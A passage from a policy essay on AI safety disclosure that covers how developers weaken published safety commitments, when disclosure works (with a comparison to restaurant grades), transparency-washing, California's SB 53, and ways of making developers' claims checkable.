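There is much less evidence on how AI developers respond. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found an exchange on Hugging Face in which the developer of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said it had retired both models, partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements. This was a change in behaviour, but it was part of a wider clean-up of the company's products, and retiring an open-weight model doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

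Publishing safety frameworks has also not stopped developers from weakening their commitments. Among 306 material changes to existing commitments, Zhu found that 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. A weaker commitment doesn't always mean weaker protection, since a developer might drop a measure that didn't work. But developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. For 70% of the weakened commitments, readers could not fully identify the change from the developer's account, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

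### Which conditions hold for AI?

Restaurant grades had several advantages that AI disclosures mostly lack.

| Condition | Restaurant grades in New York | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is simple | One letter | No common measure, and several dangers for each model |
| Someone independent measures it | City inspectors | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Readers can act on it | Diners can eat elsewhere | Customers can change supplier, but most potential victims of misuse are not customers |
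| People can count the harm | Health officials record infections | Possible for common crimes, but not for rare catastrophes |

The third condition matters most. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids the risk, but a hospital that chooses a well-protected model is still exposed to criminals who use a different one. Some customers may prefer weaker protection. A security company whose legitimate work is blocked could use published false-alarm rates to find a less strict supplier, and criminals could use published miss rates to do the same. Market pressure alone is therefore unlikely to make developers protect people who never use their products. Governments and insurers have more reason to act on behalf of those people, if they can get the information.

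Customers can still protect themselves from some failures, such as an agent that leaks patient records, but only if they have real alternatives. Shen and colleagues point out that consumers have little choice if every developer collects training data in much the same way. Safety mechanisms differ more between companies, so being able to compare them would give buyers a more useful choice.

Most buyers will need help with the comparison. People applying for a US home loan can face 50 different disclosure forms, and Shen and colleagues argue that AI disclosures would overwhelm ordinary consumers too, so policy should support journalists, academics and non-profits who can explain the details. An independent tester could, for example, run the same attacks on several companies' filters and grade each one. Given the Tennessee results, the tester would first have to show that the grades predict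 real failures.

### Reputation management or claims that others can enforce?

Some critics think disclosure can do harm by making companies look responsible without changing what they do. Shen and colleagues discuss this as "transparency-washing". A company with this aim would publish only enough to avoid embarrassment. Wan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their 2025 index, where large companies avoid very low rankings but lack incentives to be highly transparent.

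The criticism also applies to disclosure laws. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles and concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. If lawmakers treat published plans as proof of safety, they may see less need to set minimum standards. But SB 53 is a poor example of disclosure replacing stronger rules, because California's governor had already vetoed a stricter bill and the realistic alternative may have been no law.

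Defenders of disclosure reply that a published claim gives other people something to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can verify its report. It argues that developers still have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false or incomplete.

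The record is useful, but the claim about incentives is too optimistic. A developer may gain customers immediately from a reassuring statement and face questions only if someone discovers a problem with it years later. Honest disclosure can also be expensive. Shen and colleagues note that a company that reveals its use of copyrighted data may invite a lawsuit, while breaking California's training-data law could bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. The company might reasonably decide that staying silent would cost less.

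Legal duties still seem to matter. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found through interviews that developers often give low priority to disclosures only they can make, unless these help them win customers or comply with regulation. If so, voluntary disclosure will tend to omit facts that don't help sales, probably including most failures of safety mechanisms.

The defenders' argument also works only for claims specific enough to contradict. If a developer describes a test and reports a 2% miss rate, and an outside team runs the same test and gets 20%, a regulator can ask why the results differ, but the regulator can't compare a promise of "appropriate safeguards" with a test result.

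Competitors could do some of the checking. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over misleading claims about pomegranate juice while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims. AI companies also have the skill and motive to test each other's filters, but each would have a reason to publish only its rivals' failures, so an independent tester would still need to confirm the results.

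Regulators also need to keep developers from changing their written commitments unnoticed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it. This would take little work for a company that already marks up its revisions, and it would make a weakened commitment much harder to present as an improvement. The EU's AI Office already receives revised frameworks from companies that signed the Code, so it could check those lists against the text.
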